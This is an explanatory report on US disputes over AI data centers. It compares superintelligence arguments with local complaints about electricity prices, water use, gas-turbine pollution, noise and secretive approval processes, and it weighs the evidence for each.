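# Superintelligence claims and local complaints in the public debate over AI data centers

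## What are the two kinds of argument, and why do they meet at data centers?

Data centers are buildings full of computers, and the largest ones now under construction in the United States are mainly for training and running artificial intelligence (AI) models. Since 2025, plans to build them have set off disputes in town halls, state capitals and Congress. People make two kinds of argument in these disputes. Some object to a particular building, saying that it will raise their electricity bills or pollute their air, or that officials approved it without asking them. Others argue about where AI is heading. They say that machines far more capable than people are close, and will either save the world or ruin it. Most of the evidence on how the two kinds of argument interact comes from the United States in 2025 and 2026.

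Both kinds of argument were present at a small protest in Kenilworth, New Jersey, on July 18, 2026. Kenilworth has fewer than 8,500 residents, and the cloud-computing company CoreWeave is building a $1.8 billion data center complex there. Spitfire News reported that a few dozen people lined the main road, angry about bills, water, construction noise 200 feet from one woman's house, and a council that they said had informed nobody. A national group called Humans First co-hosted the protest. Its chair, the conservative activist Amy Kremer, had called for protest against both data centers and "the dangerous AI systems being built within them", according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, had incubated Humans First and lent it money.

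The two arguments appeared at the same protest but had little else in common. In Transformer's profile of Kremer, *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, most of the protesters who spoke to the reporter knew Humans First only by name. "My focus is on opposing the data center," said Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the event. No resident quoted in either account brought up superintelligence, though someone had chalked "NO AI" on the pavement.

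### What a large data center needs from a town

Companies train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips for weeks or months, and they need chips again whenever someone uses the finished model. More computation has tended to produce more capable models, so each company wants more chips than it had last year and data centers to house them. Large technology firms and AI startups are on course to invest between $630 billion and $700 billion in 2026, 62% more than in 2025, according to *Meta's $27 billion AI data center is causing chaos* (Goldman, 2026).

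A data center's size is usually measured by the electricity it uses. The largest draw hundreds of megawatts, but in Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota, a proposal for a 5-megawatt facility was enough to make the council pass a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to building, according to Axios' *Small Minnesota data centers fueling bigger AI backlash* (2026). Meta, the parent company of Facebook, is planning a 5-gigawatt complex called Hyperion in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Its capacity will be a thousand times that of the Minnesota proposal and enough for about 4 million average homes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 10 million-square-foot Louisiana data center* (2026).

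Hyperion is a fair example of a project at the top of that range. It started with 2,250 acres of former farmland, and Goldman learned that Meta had since acquired roughly 1,400 more next door. To supply the power, the utility, Entergy, needs new high-voltage lines and gas-fired plants. State regulators had authorized three of those plants by March 2026, when Fortune (2026) reported that Entergy would need their approval for more. Computers turn the electricity they use into heat, and operators of very large data centers commonly want a steady supply of water to carry it away.

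About 3,700 construction workers were connected to the site when Goldman visited, and the number was expected to peak at 5,000. The surrounding parish is rural, and a quarter of its residents live below the poverty line. On one dead-end road with eight houses, developers were building two trailer parks with space for up to 700 hookups. Far fewer people will work at the site once construction ends. *Meta Selects Northeast Louisiana*, Louisiana Economic Development's announcement of the deal, promised 500 or more direct jobs. Louisiana exempted the servers and other equipment from sales tax, and Meta pays the parish a negotiated annual fee instead of full property tax.

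Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026) points out that a developer has to file for planning approval, win a zoning ruling, get a water permit and find elected officials who will approve the project. These requirements largely explain why people end up arguing about AI at local government meetings set up to deal with issues like parking.

### Superintelligence as a promise and as a warning

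Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. (Since September 2026 the US administration has also used "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI of every kind.) The singularity is the idea that AI improving AI would bring change too fast for people to foresee or steer. The mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965 how a machine better than people at designing machines could design a still better one, which could do the same in turn. Existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. People who see this risk in AI worry that a superintelligent system might pursue aims its makers never intended and be too capable for anyone to correct.

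People use ideas about superintelligence in two opposite ways. The first is as a promise, which gives them a reason to build faster. If superintelligence would cure diseases and make everyone rich, delay would do terrible harm, and many American supporters also worry that China will get there first. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that humanity was already "past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". An event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing returns, and "takeoff" is the field's word for a period of very rapid AI progress. *As Towns and Cities Fight Off Data Centers, Calls Grow*, an article on the local campaigns, contrasted that sentence with the threat from the data centers themselves, which it called "concrete and immediate".

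Others see the same forecast as a warning and a reason to stop. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio have joined a call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the public accepts it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. Sen. Bernie Sanders and Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez cite that call in the findings of their *AI Data Center Moratorium* bill, published by Sanders's office.

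Enthusiasts and people alarmed by AI both think that something enormous is coming, probably soon, so evidence that it is far off would weaken both cases. The enthusiasts need to be more confident, though, because someone who wants to stop can argue that even a modest chance of catastrophe is too high. If enthusiasts ask a town to put up with trucks and turbines for the sake of a cure for cancer, their argument works only if the cure is fairly likely and this particular data center matters to finding it.

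### Why here

A person in Minnesota who dislikes the direction of AI has no vote on what OpenAI trains next, but she can speak for a few minutes before her city council when it considers a data center, and the council can reject the project. More than 20 people spoke at the Inver Grove Heights meeting. Most of them objected to noise and electricity use, but one said, "These data centers are for AI," and added that it would not turn out well.

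The two arguments also meet at data centers for a physical reason: the chips that draw the power are the same ones that would train a superintelligent system, if anyone manages to build one. A campaigner who wants to slow AI and a neighbor worried about losing sleep can therefore ask the same seven people to reject the same data center.

Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) goes further and argues that data centers draw public anger about AI in general because they are its most visible part. This may be true of some of the roughly two-thirds of Americans who tell pollsters they oppose a data center in their area, but it fits less well with what people tell local officials. American Sentiment's *America on Data Centers* collected 10,202 public comments made to 417 local governments in 2026, and only 21% mentioned AI, while 36% mentioned water. People may hold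 back a worry that they think a zoning board will ignore, so the count records what speakers chose to argue and is only indirect evidence of what motivated them.

When developers and industry advocates speak to local audiences, they also turn from superintelligence to practical benefits, so both sides of the local debate talk about specific, checkable effects. WHYY's *New Castle County residents fight back against proposed data center* describes a public meeting in Delaware where an industry advocate talked about banks, hospitals, first responders and cheap internet access, and residents responded by raising energy use and bills. In Louisiana, Meta emphasized $1.6 billion in contracts with local companies in its statement about Hyperion (Fortune, 2026).

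### What a frame does

The political communication scholar Robert Entman gave the standard account of framing in 1993. In his account, framing an issue means selecting some parts of it and making them stand out in a way that does up to four things: define a problem, identify a cause, pass a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. One sentence can do several of these, and listeners often fill in the ones that the speaker leaves out.

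In *Drain the AI Swamp*, Tangermann quotes a digital artist and former programmer who objected at a council meeting in Ravenna, Ohio, that officials wanted the town to "drain our reservoirs so a chatbot can write a poem". Here is that remark beside the call that Hinton and Bengio joined, with the unstated parts filled in.

| Function | The Ravenna speaker | The call for a prohibition |
|---|---|---|
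| Problem | The town loses water it needs | AI could slip out of human control |
| Cause | Companies that want the water for chatbots | Developers who press on before anyone knows how to do it safely |
| Judgement | A trivial use is displacing a vital one | It is reckless to proceed without scientific agreement or public consent |
| Remedy | The council should refuse | A ban until both exist |

The remedies differ most in who could carry them out. A city council can vote down a rezoning in an evening, while a prohibition on superintelligence would need national governments, probably several, and a way to check compliance. Enthusiasts for superintelligence address the same subject but change all four entries: the problem becomes disease or Chinese dominance, the cause is delay, the obstructive neighbor is in the wrong, and the remedy is to build.

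A frame can be effective and still mislead. The Ravenna remark is persuasive largely because it mentions a poem, the silliest use of the machines, and leaves out uses such as medical research. The word "drain" also adds to the effect.

### Concrete claims and well-supported claims

These arguments differ both in how concrete they are and in how well the evidence supports them. A concrete claim names a specific effect on identifiable people that somebody could check, though nobody may have checked it yet. Some concrete claims are well supported and others are not, and the same is true of less concrete claims. Sorting the arguments into sober local complaints and wild talk about the future confuses concreteness with evidence.

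- Concrete and well supported: Entergy's residential customers will pay for a transmission line that serves Meta's data center.
- Concrete and poorly supported: this council member took a bribe to approve the project.
- Abstract and well supported: a handful of companies make most of the important decisions about advanced AI.
- Abstract and poorly supported: superintelligence is certain to kill everyone, or certain to cure every disease.

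The first example is strong because 404 Media found it in Entergy's own application to regulators, and a utility has little reason to exaggerate a charge to its ratepayers, the customers who pay its regulated prices. According to the same application, the charge is small. CBS News' *Some Louisiana residents bristle at rising energy costs* reported that Entergy also says Meta's arrival will lower bills overall. That claim is just as concrete, but it deserves more scrutiny because it is a forecast from a company that gains if people believe it.

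On bribery, American Sentiment describes the accusations of corruption in its thousands of comments as "overwhelmingly false". That is the project's own judgment, and a secret payment is hard to rule out, but an accuser without evidence has not met the burden of proof either. The abstract claim about a handful of companies is stronger, since the investment figures above and the small number of firms behind them support it reasonably well. The problem with the last example is the word "certain". Saying "possible" instead would make it a different claim, supported by different evidence.

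Many real statements don't fit neatly into either kind of argument. In the City of Tucson's *Regulations for Large-Scale Data Centers* (2026), a compilation of residents' letters, one writer warns that a proposed data center will consume 31 million gallons of drinking water. She doesn't say over what period, so readers can't tell whether that is a lot. She adds, without giving a basis, that the total could reach the hundreds of millions. Another writer has a 500-foot well that serves his property and four others, and he fears that the water table will fall. His worry is specific, but whether it is justified depends on where the data center would draw its water and how much, which readers can't determine from his letter.

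Hyperbole here means stating a claim more strongly than the evidence supports. A resident can exaggerate about a reservoir, and a chief executive can exaggerate about the singularity. Whether a claim counts as hyperbole can also change as evidence accumulates. A forecast about AI that was a guess in 2023 may be well supported now, and a fear about bills may fade once the contracts are public.

### Who is speaking

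Developers, utilities, state development agencies and many local officials make the case for building. The developers include Meta and CoreWeave, along with the Data Center Coalition, a trade association of technology firms and builders. Levy (2026) reported in *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain* that some in the industry say opponents spread falsehoods about polluted water and air. Union workers often speak in favor as well. They were the only group in American Sentiment's collection that mostly spoke in favor, at 79%, though that figure is based on just 183 comments.

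Local opponents are residents such as Spaziani and the groups they form, usually to fight a single project. AI safety campaigners, such as the Center for AI Safety, work publicly to reduce catastrophic or existential risk from advanced AI. Present-harms critics, such as the research group AI Now Institute, hold that the debate should centre on what AI and its owners do to people today. AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* focuses on scarce jobs, tax breaks and pollution, and cites an Indiana utility's finding that data centers create 100 times fewer jobs per unit of power than other industries.

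Politicians from both parties have joined the debate, and they often combine the two kinds of argument. In July 2026 Gov. Kathy Hochul of New York imposed the first statewide moratorium on very large data centers, for up to a year, citing the environment and the electricity grid (Fortune, 2026). Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would lift their proposed national halt only once safeguards protected both utility prices and "the future of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

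Some speakers belong to more than one group. An AI safety nonprofit backs Humans First, a Tea Party organizer is its public face, and local opponents attend its rallies. Some of the people most affected may hardly speak. In *Data center expansion and the AI backlash* (2026), the Purdue University researcher Vasundhara Kaul told Grossmann that counties with larger non-white populations tend to have more data centers, even after she and her colleagues accounted for population, available land and state tax policy. Grossmann summarized the pattern by saying that many data centers are built in places with less capacity to object. A record of angry meetings will tend to miss those places.

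## How well founded are the complaints about electricity, water, air and noise?

The evidence for these four complaints is very uneven. Data centers have raised electricity costs in the mid-Atlantic states since 2025, but economists disagree about whether they raised or lowered prices across the country before then. Their water use is small nationally but large in a few towns. The air pollution complaint is strongest where a company burns gas on site, as xAI did in Memphis. Researchers have measured noise less than the other three problems.

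### How a new customer changes everyone else's bill

Much of a household's electricity bill pays for poles, wires, power plants and other things whose cost barely depends on how much power people use. State regulators have traditionally set prices by allowing a utility a rate of return on the value of its equipment, adding its operating expenses, and dividing the total among customers, according to *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026), a review supported by Google.org.

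If a utility has fixed costs F and sells Q units of electricity, each unit carries F/Q of fixed cost. A data center that adds dF in costs and dQ in sales changes this average to (F + dF)/(Q + dQ). The average falls if and only if dF/dQ is below F/Q, meaning that each unit the data center buys adds less cost than each existing unit already carries.

This example uses an invented utility with $1 billion of fixed costs and sales of 20 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A new data center campus uses 5 TWh a year, or about 570 megawatts around the clock. The last column is for a household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year.

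| Case | Fixed cost | Sales | Average per kWh | Household's yearly share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the campus | $1.00 billion | 20 TWh | 5.0 cents | $500 |
| Campus adds $150 million of cost | $1.15 billion | 25 TWh | 4.6 cents | $460 |
| Campus adds $400 million of cost | $1.40 billion | 25 TWh | 5.6 cents | $560 |
| Utility spends $400 million and the campus never opens | $1.40 billion | 20 TWh | 7.0 cents | $700 |

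The break-even point is $250 million. This assumes that the utility spreads its costs evenly, which regulators don't have to allow. If they made the campus pay the whole $400 million, everyone else would stay at 5.0 cents. By the same arithmetic, Entergy's prediction of lower bills for Louisiana households could be right even if it charges them for a transmission line that serves Meta, provided Meta pays enough toward the rest of the system for long enough.

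### Capacity auctions

Data centers can also raise household bills through the capacity auctions that grid operators hold in some regions. In these auctions, power plants offer to be available in a future year and are paid for this on top of what they earn from selling electricity. The operator forecasts peak demand, buys enough capacity to cover it with a margin, and pays every plant it selects roughly the price of the most expensive offer it accepted. If new data centers raise the forecast, the price can therefore rise for all the capacity, including what existing customers needed anyway.

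Suppose an operator needs 100 units at $100 each, so customers pay $10,000. Then a forecast of new data centers raises the requirement to 105 units and the price to $150 each. Even if the data centers pay for their own five units, everyone else now pays $15,000 for the same 100 units.

Something like this has happened at PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in Washington, D.C., and all or part of 13 states. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, compares each auction with a scenario without data center demand. According to its *Market Monitor Report* (2026), data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the most recent auction, and for $29.4 billion, or 46%, over the last four.

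The firm also estimated the effect on the total wholesale price, which is what suppliers pay for the power they sell to households. In the first half of 2026 that price was $114.50 per megawatt-hour, nearly 11% more than the $103.40 it would have been without data centers' effect on the capacity market. A household using 10,000 kWh a year would pay about $110 more annually if its supplier passed on the full increase. As Utility Dive (2026) reported, the firm's estimates don't count any effect of data centers on the price of the electricity itself or on transmission, so the true figure may well be higher.

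Still, PJM's wholesale costs rose by $38 per megawatt-hour between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and capacity charges from data centers account for less than a third of that. Energy costs, which were extreme in January, account for more. Data centers probably raised those somewhat too by adding to demand, but cold weather and fuel prices also matter.

Households have been paying for data centers that don't exist yet. Utility Dive reported that in PJM's December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the market monitor attributed to data centers came from ones not yet built. Some of them may never open. Howland (2026) reported in *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* that a planned special purchase of generating capacity might shrink from 6,800 megawatts to as little as 630, because utilities had lowered their forecasts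 of large new loads. Later that month, state consumer advocates and the market monitor asked PJM to postpone its December 2026 auction, warning that going ahead as planned could cost consumers billions unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut*).

The best counterargument is that prices did rise, but PJM is to blame. In *Full of Cold Air*, Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and they estimate that errors in it cost residents $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data about the AI industry. Their argument doesn't really conflict with the monitor's, though. If a badly designed auction turns a modest rise in demand into a huge rise in price, removing either the added demand or the bad design would have saved people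 money. The monitor's method removes only the demand, so it attributes the whole difference to data centers.

### What the studies of retail prices found

Outside capacity auctions, the evidence is more mixed, and some of it favors the industry. Economists at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle compared states between 2019 and 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less where electricity demand grew more. AEI's *Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills* uses this finding to argue that data centers are wrongly blamed. It also quotes the conclusion of Virginia's legislative auditor that current rates "appropriately allocate costs" to the customers responsible for them, including data centers. Virginia's prices have risen at about the average rate, even though data centers use more than a fifth of the state's electricity.

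Comparisons between states can mislead because developers choose where to build. If they prefer places where power is cheap and likely to stay cheap, data centers and low prices will go together even if data centers do nothing to lower prices. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, tried to avoid this problem by using a 1947 map of planned interstate highways. Fiber-optic cables tend to follow the highways, and data centers tend to follow the cables. The length of highway planned for a state in 1947 should therefore predict how many data centers it has now, but should have no other connection to its electricity prices after accounting for population and economic output. Using only the variation in data centers predicted by the map, they estimated that doubling data center capacity lowered residential prices by 3.5% between 2015 and 2024.

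The design is clever, but the result depends heavily on it. The map predicts data centers only weakly over the full period, and the plausible range runs from a 1.4% fall to a 12.1% fall. Ordinary comparisons within states and a test of year-to-year changes both gave effects close to zero. The authors say that data centers lowered the average customer's rates by 6% between 2019 and 2024, but their estimate for those years alone would imply a fall of about 3%. Two of the three authors work at EPRI, a research institute that utilities largely fund. All three authors acknowledge that the result could reverse, for example if gas turbines and transformers run short or if utilities build for data centers that never arrive (the last row of the table above).

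*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion. It matched the arrival of data centers from 2010 to 2024 with individual utilities' prices and investments, and found that arrival raised residential rates by 2.1%. The effect on average rates was larger, at 5.6%, among investor-owned utilities, which earn a return on what they build. It was smaller where the new demand made fuller use of the existing system, as the F/Q arithmetic predicts. *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the consultancy E3, mentions a Georgia Tech paper that also found a small increase. According to E3, a recent Berkeley Lab study found that prices usually rise more slowly where demand is growing, but that PJM is an exception.

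The disagreement is over a few percent in either direction, which isn't enough to explain the increases people see on their bills. Residential prices rose 42% in the five years to early 2026. They roughly kept pace with inflation until 2024, as Rivera Rivota and colleagues point out, and rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025. Their review lists several causes that have little to do with data centers. Wildfire costs add about 4 cents per kWh in California, and repairs after the winter storms of 2024 cost a typical Central Maine Power household about $20 a month. The review also uses Berkeley Lab data to show that inflation-adjusted prices fell in 23 states between 2019 and 2025. Masley argues in *Data centers & electricity* that as of 2025 data centers hadn't raised the national average household bill at all, and his claim is defensible for that period.

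This evidence is of little use for 2026 or later, though, because the two main statistical studies stop in 2024, and the first of the four PJM auctions with large data center charges covered the year that began in June 2025. Estimates for those years have to come from models. *Processing Power* (Kay, Reaser and Taylor, 2026) simulated which power plants would run in each hour with and without data centers. It found that existing data centers had raised wholesale prices by 2% to 6% on average, and that planned ones could raise them by 20% to 50% by 2028, depending on how many open and how hard they run. Wholesale supply is roughly 30% to 50% of a household's bill, so the effect so far would be at most about 3% of a bill, and the effect in 2028 might be 6% to 25% if suppliers passed it all on. The model leaves out trade between regions, so these estimates are rough.

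Policy affects how much data centers raise household electricity bills. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) modelled 371 announced projects in Texas, with a combined demand of 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In one representative case, households paid 1.64 cents more per kWh, or about $16 more a month for a home using 1,000 kWh. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase and transmission charges for the rest. Letting developers build new gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents, while exempting data centers from sharing transmission costs raised it to 1.87 cents. Several technology companies have promised in some form to pay for their own power lines, which in Texas would therefore address the smaller part of the increase.

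### How 267% became a household bill

The most widely repeated number in the argument over bills is 267%, which began as a reasonable finding and turned into a false claim. Bloomberg's *AI Data Centers Are Sending Power Bills Soaring* (September 2025) examined wholesale electricity prices at thousands of nodes, the points on the grid where the market sets a local price. At some nodes near data centers, the price was 267% higher in April 2025 than in April 2020. Bloomberg's summary used the word "wholesale" but added that the cost was "being passed on to customers", and the headline was about bills.

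Two days later, Semafor reported in *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025) that some locations near data centers "faced power costs as much as 267% higher". The article used the word "wholesale" only in the description of a chart. Sen. Elizabeth Warren and other senators used the figure in a letter to technology companies that December. CBS News and Fortune later described it as an increase in consumers' bills. On June 5, 2026, Warren wrote that people living near a large data center had seen their electricity bills rise "by as much as 267%" in five years.

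In a fact-check for PolitiFact, *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*, McCullough (2026) traced most of this history and rated her claim Mostly False. The largest increases he found in average residential prices between March 2021 and March 2026 were 94% in Washington, D.C., 74% in Maryland and 73% in Maine. Data centers contributed to the increases in D.C. and Maryland through PJM's auctions. But Maine has few large data centers and isn't in PJM, so people should be cautious about attributing any state's increase to data centers.

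The 267% rise was in wholesale prices, not in bills. If supply makes up 30% to 50% of a bill, passing on the full rise would increase the bill by 80% to 134%. The figure was also a maximum, and prices rose much less at most nodes. It described places near data centers but didn't show that data centers caused the rise. The comparison also started from April 2020, the first full month of pandemic lockdowns, when electricity demand and gas prices were both unusually low, so almost any comparison with that month looks alarming.

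Warren could have made a strong point with the market monitor's figures, which are official and attribute billions of dollars to data centers specifically.

### Water

In a warm climate, evaporating water is often the cheapest way to cool a data center. Each liter that evaporates removes about two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat. A 100-megawatt data center cooled only by evaporation would therefore use around 900,000 gallons a day, about as much as 3,000 American households using 300 gallons a day each. Most data centers of that size use less. Outside air does some of the cooling in mild weather, and some designs circulate the same water in a sealed loop and release the heat through equipment that works like a large radiator. Microsoft announced in 2024 that its new designs would evaporate no water for cooling.

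The drawback of sealed systems is that they usually need more electricity, and many power plants evaporate water too. Researchers call the water lost at the data center direct use and the water lost at power plants indirect use. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* estimated direct use at about 17 billion gallons in 2023 and indirect use at 211 billion. The indirect figure depends heavily on how one counts evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, which would lose water even without data centers.

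Data centers' direct use of 17 billion gallons of water a year is about 48 million gallons a day. According to the US Geological Survey, American public water systems withdrew about 39 billion gallons a day in 2015, so data centers' direct use equals roughly 0.1% of that. This slightly understates their share of the water consumed, because some of what public systems withdraw returns to rivers as treated wastewater, while the water data centers evaporate doesn't. Even so, the claim that AI is draining the country's water is far from true, and the laboratory's projections of growth to 2028 don't change that.

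But water is supplied locally, so national averages can miss heavy use in one city. In The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 16,000 people, Google's data centers used 355 million gallons in 2021, which was 29% of all the water the city supplied. Residents benefited from Google's agreement to pay for upgrades to the city's water system, but a single customer that large affects decisions about wells and reservoirs for decades. A water system also has to be big enough for its busiest summer day, when evaporative cooling needs the most water.

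Water is more tightly limited around Phoenix. In 2023 Arizona stopped approving new subdivisions there that relied only on local groundwater, after state modelling found that the aquifer couldn't meet all the expected demand over the next hundred years. A data center that evaporates groundwater there competes with other users for that limited supply, although farms in the region still use far more. A peer-reviewed 2021 study by Siddik, Shehabi and Marston found that about a fifth of the direct water footprint of American data centers came from watersheds under moderate to high stress. The rest came from places where water is less scarce, so a project's location and cooling design are much better guides to its effect on local water than any industry-wide figure.

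The Tucson letter gives no time period for its figure of 31 million gallons. The data center would need as much water as about 280 households if that is a year's use, but as much as over 100,000 households if it is a day's use. Professional writers make the same kind of mistake. In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data center Google had proposed in Chile would use more than a thousand times as much water as all the residents of the surrounding city. The comparison rested on a confusion between liters and cubic meters, which Hao later acknowledged. The corrected figure is a fraction of what the residents use, though still a lot for one building in a country with a long drought.

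### Air: the turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Most data centers burn fuel on site only when they run backup diesel generators in emergencies or regular tests. The rest of their air pollution comes from power plants that may be hundreds of miles away, so neighbors can't easily identify it. Kay and colleagues found that the extra demand for electricity often brings dirtier plants into use.

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened a data center called Colossus in an old appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. It wanted more power than the local utility could deliver in time, so it brought in gas turbines on trailers. The site is close to Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood in a county that already had poor air quality. By the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents local opponents, had counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. None of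 the turbines had an air permit.

Burning gas at high temperature makes nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form ozone. Using manufacturers' data, the law center estimated that the 35 turbines could emit between 1,200 and 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides if they ran all year, probably more than any other industrial site in the city. The county health department had said that turbines didn't need a permit if they stayed for less than a year. In July 2025 it issued a permit for 15 turbines, with pollution controls and a limit of 87 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. Much of the difference between the estimate and the limit comes from controls that a permit can require, which is a good argument for permits.

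The measurements of air pollution near xAI's site are not conclusive. A contractor for the city of Memphis took samples at three places in June 2025 and found no dangerous levels of the pollutants it tested for. It sampled on only two days and didn't test for ozone, as the law center pointed out. University of Tennessee researchers, whose work TIME reported, found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site were 79% higher than before xAI arrived. But peak levels are the most dramatic measure, and a satellite measures the gas in a whole column of air, not just the air near the ground that people breathe.

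Opponents have a stronger case that xAI ran a small power station without permits or adequate controls than that it has made particular people ill. The first claim became stronger in January 2026, when the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rejected the idea that putting a turbine on a trailer exempts it from permits, in a revised rule for gas turbines. The second may be true, but showing it would take years of health data, and asthma was common in the area before the turbines came.

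The dispute then spread a few miles south, across the state line to Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI set up turbines to power a second data center. In February 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it would sue over 27 turbines that had no permits. Mississippi regulators approved a permit for 41 permanent turbines in March, despite strong opposition at public hearings, and the NAACP sued in federal court in April. xAI has said that it follows the law and that state rules allowed it to run temporary turbines without a permit. The permit for the permanent turbines doesn't settle whether the company broke the law before it had one.

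Memphis is an extreme case, and not every data center pollutes like this, but it is no longer unique. Developers who would have to wait years for a grid connection have a strong reason to generate their own power, so residents elsewhere can reasonably ask whether a project will include turbines and what pollution controls they will have.

### Noise

Data center noise comes mostly from fans and chillers, which run day and night, and occasionally from generators. Decibels are logarithmic, so ten identical machines are 10 decibels louder than one, which people hear as roughly twice as loud. Sound from a compact source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. Equipment that measures 75 decibels at 50 feet would measure about 63 at 200 feet and 51 at 800, if no wall or hill stood in the way. A few hundred extra feet can therefore determine whether the noise is a problem for neighbors.

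Local noise limits are often around 55 to 65 decibels at the property line, and a data center can comply with them and still keep people awake. The EPA's 1974 guideline for outdoor noise in residential areas is a day-and-night average of 55 decibels, calculated by adding 10 decibels to sound at night. With that penalty, a constant hum of 55 decibels averages about 61, so it would have to stay below 49 to meet the guideline. The World Health Organization's 2009 guideline for Europe recommends no more than 40 decibels outside at night.

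Most noise ordinances use A-weighted decibels, which count low frequencies less because human ears are less sensitive to them. Low frequencies also pass through walls more easily than high ones, so a resident may hear a drone in her bedroom that hardly registers on an inspector's meter outside. AEI defends the industry by citing a 2024 report on data centers from Virginia's legislative auditor. The same report found that most data centers didn't cause noise problems, but that the constant hum had become a real problem for some people living nearby.

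The most alarming noise readings come from bitcoin mines, not AI data centers. In Granbury, Texas, residents near a bitcoin mine recorded about 70 to 90 decibels, TIME reported in 2024, and many blamed the noise for headaches, poor sleep and hearing loss. Texas law presumes that a noise is unreasonable only above 85 decibels, which is about as loud as a lawn mower. Bitcoin mines often cool their machines with thousands of small, loud fans in open-sided containers, so they are a poor guide to the noise from a modern AI data center, which keeps its equipment behind walls.

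After years of complaints about a hum from one data center, Chandler, Arizona, began in 2022 to require developers to measure the sound level before they build and to show afterwards that the data center hasn't raised it. This gives both sides a baseline, which most disputes about noise lack. Peer-reviewed studies of people who live near data centers are still scarce, so claims about long-term harm to health are mostly based on research on traffic and aircraft noise. That research links noise at night to poor sleep and heart disease, but a steady hum differs from the sound of passing trucks, and nobody yet knows how well the findings apply to it.

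## What do residents mean when they say they had no say?

Usually they mean that they heard about a project after their officials had spent months discussing it with the developer. Sometimes they mean that their officials rejected the project and it went ahead anyway. Some also mean that nobody asked them whether they wanted AI at all, which a town can do much less about.

A developer could fix every problem with bills, water, air and noise and still leave these complaints unanswered. Research on wind farms suggests that such complaints matter. In 2018 Jeremy Firestone and colleagues reported that, in a national survey of people living within five miles of a wind turbine, those who thought the planning process had been fair tended to like the turbines more. Part of this link probably runs the other way, because people who get the result they want tend to think well of the process. Complaints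 about process are therefore most convincing when they name something that others can check, such as who signed an agreement and when.

### The steps to approval

A large project usually goes through six steps, though the order varies and some of them overlap.

| Step | Who decides | What residents learn | Whether they can refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land option: the developer pays for the right to buy a site later at a set price | Developer and landowner | Usually nothing | No |
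| Non-disclosure agreement: officials promise to keep the company's name and plans secret | Developer and officials, often staff | Usually nothing, or a code name | No |
| Rezoning: the local government changes what an owner may build on the land | Planning commission advises; council or county board votes | Formal notice and a public hearing | Yes, through their representatives and in some places by referendum |
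| Tax abatement: a government gives up part of the tax it would collect | Council, county or state | An agenda item and a vote, though state exemptions often apply automatically | Sometimes, through their representatives |
| Utility contract: the developer agrees terms for power | Utility and developer, often with review by state regulators | A filing, often with key terms blacked out | No, though they can comment or formally intervene |
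| State permits for air and water | Environmental agency | A draft permit and a comment period | Only by showing that the project would break the rules |

A rezoning vote is the main chance elected local officials have to reject a project because they think it is wrong for the town. If the land is already zoned for industry, there may be no such vote, and planning staff may only have to check that the drawings follow the code.

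Officials often have reasons to favor a project before residents hear about it. Mullenbach (2026) explains in *Americans hate AI so much* that small towns with few other options want the property tax revenue. Some utilities, which profit from what they build, also lobby for the zoning changes that data centers need.

By the time a project reaches the state permit stage, residents can only argue about whether it meets legal limits, and they may not get a hearing even on that. Public Citizen, an advocacy group that objected to one such decision, says in its statement *TCEQ Dismisses Community Concerns* that Texas's environmental regulator went against the advice of the state's public interest counsel and denied every request to challenge three air permits for a data center and its power plants near Amarillo.

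### Secrecy

Companies ask for non-disclosure agreements partly to stop landowners from raising their prices and partly to hide their plans from competitors. Officials sign because they fear losing the project to another town. Researchers at the University of Mary Washington found that 25 of 31 local governments in Virginia with existing or planned data centers had signed such agreements.

The worry about land prices ends once the developer has options on all the land it needs, which is normally before the rezoning hearing. The worry about competitors lasts longer, and it led to a dispute in The Dalles, Oregon. In 2021 The Oregonian asked the city how much water Google's data centers used. The city said the figure was a trade secret and sued the newspaper to avoid releasing it. Google paid the city's legal costs. While the case was pending, the city council approved a new water agreement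 with Google. Residents learned that Google used 29% of the city's water only after the city settled, 13 months into the lawsuit. Google has since started publishing water use for individual sites, so the secret probably had little commercial value.

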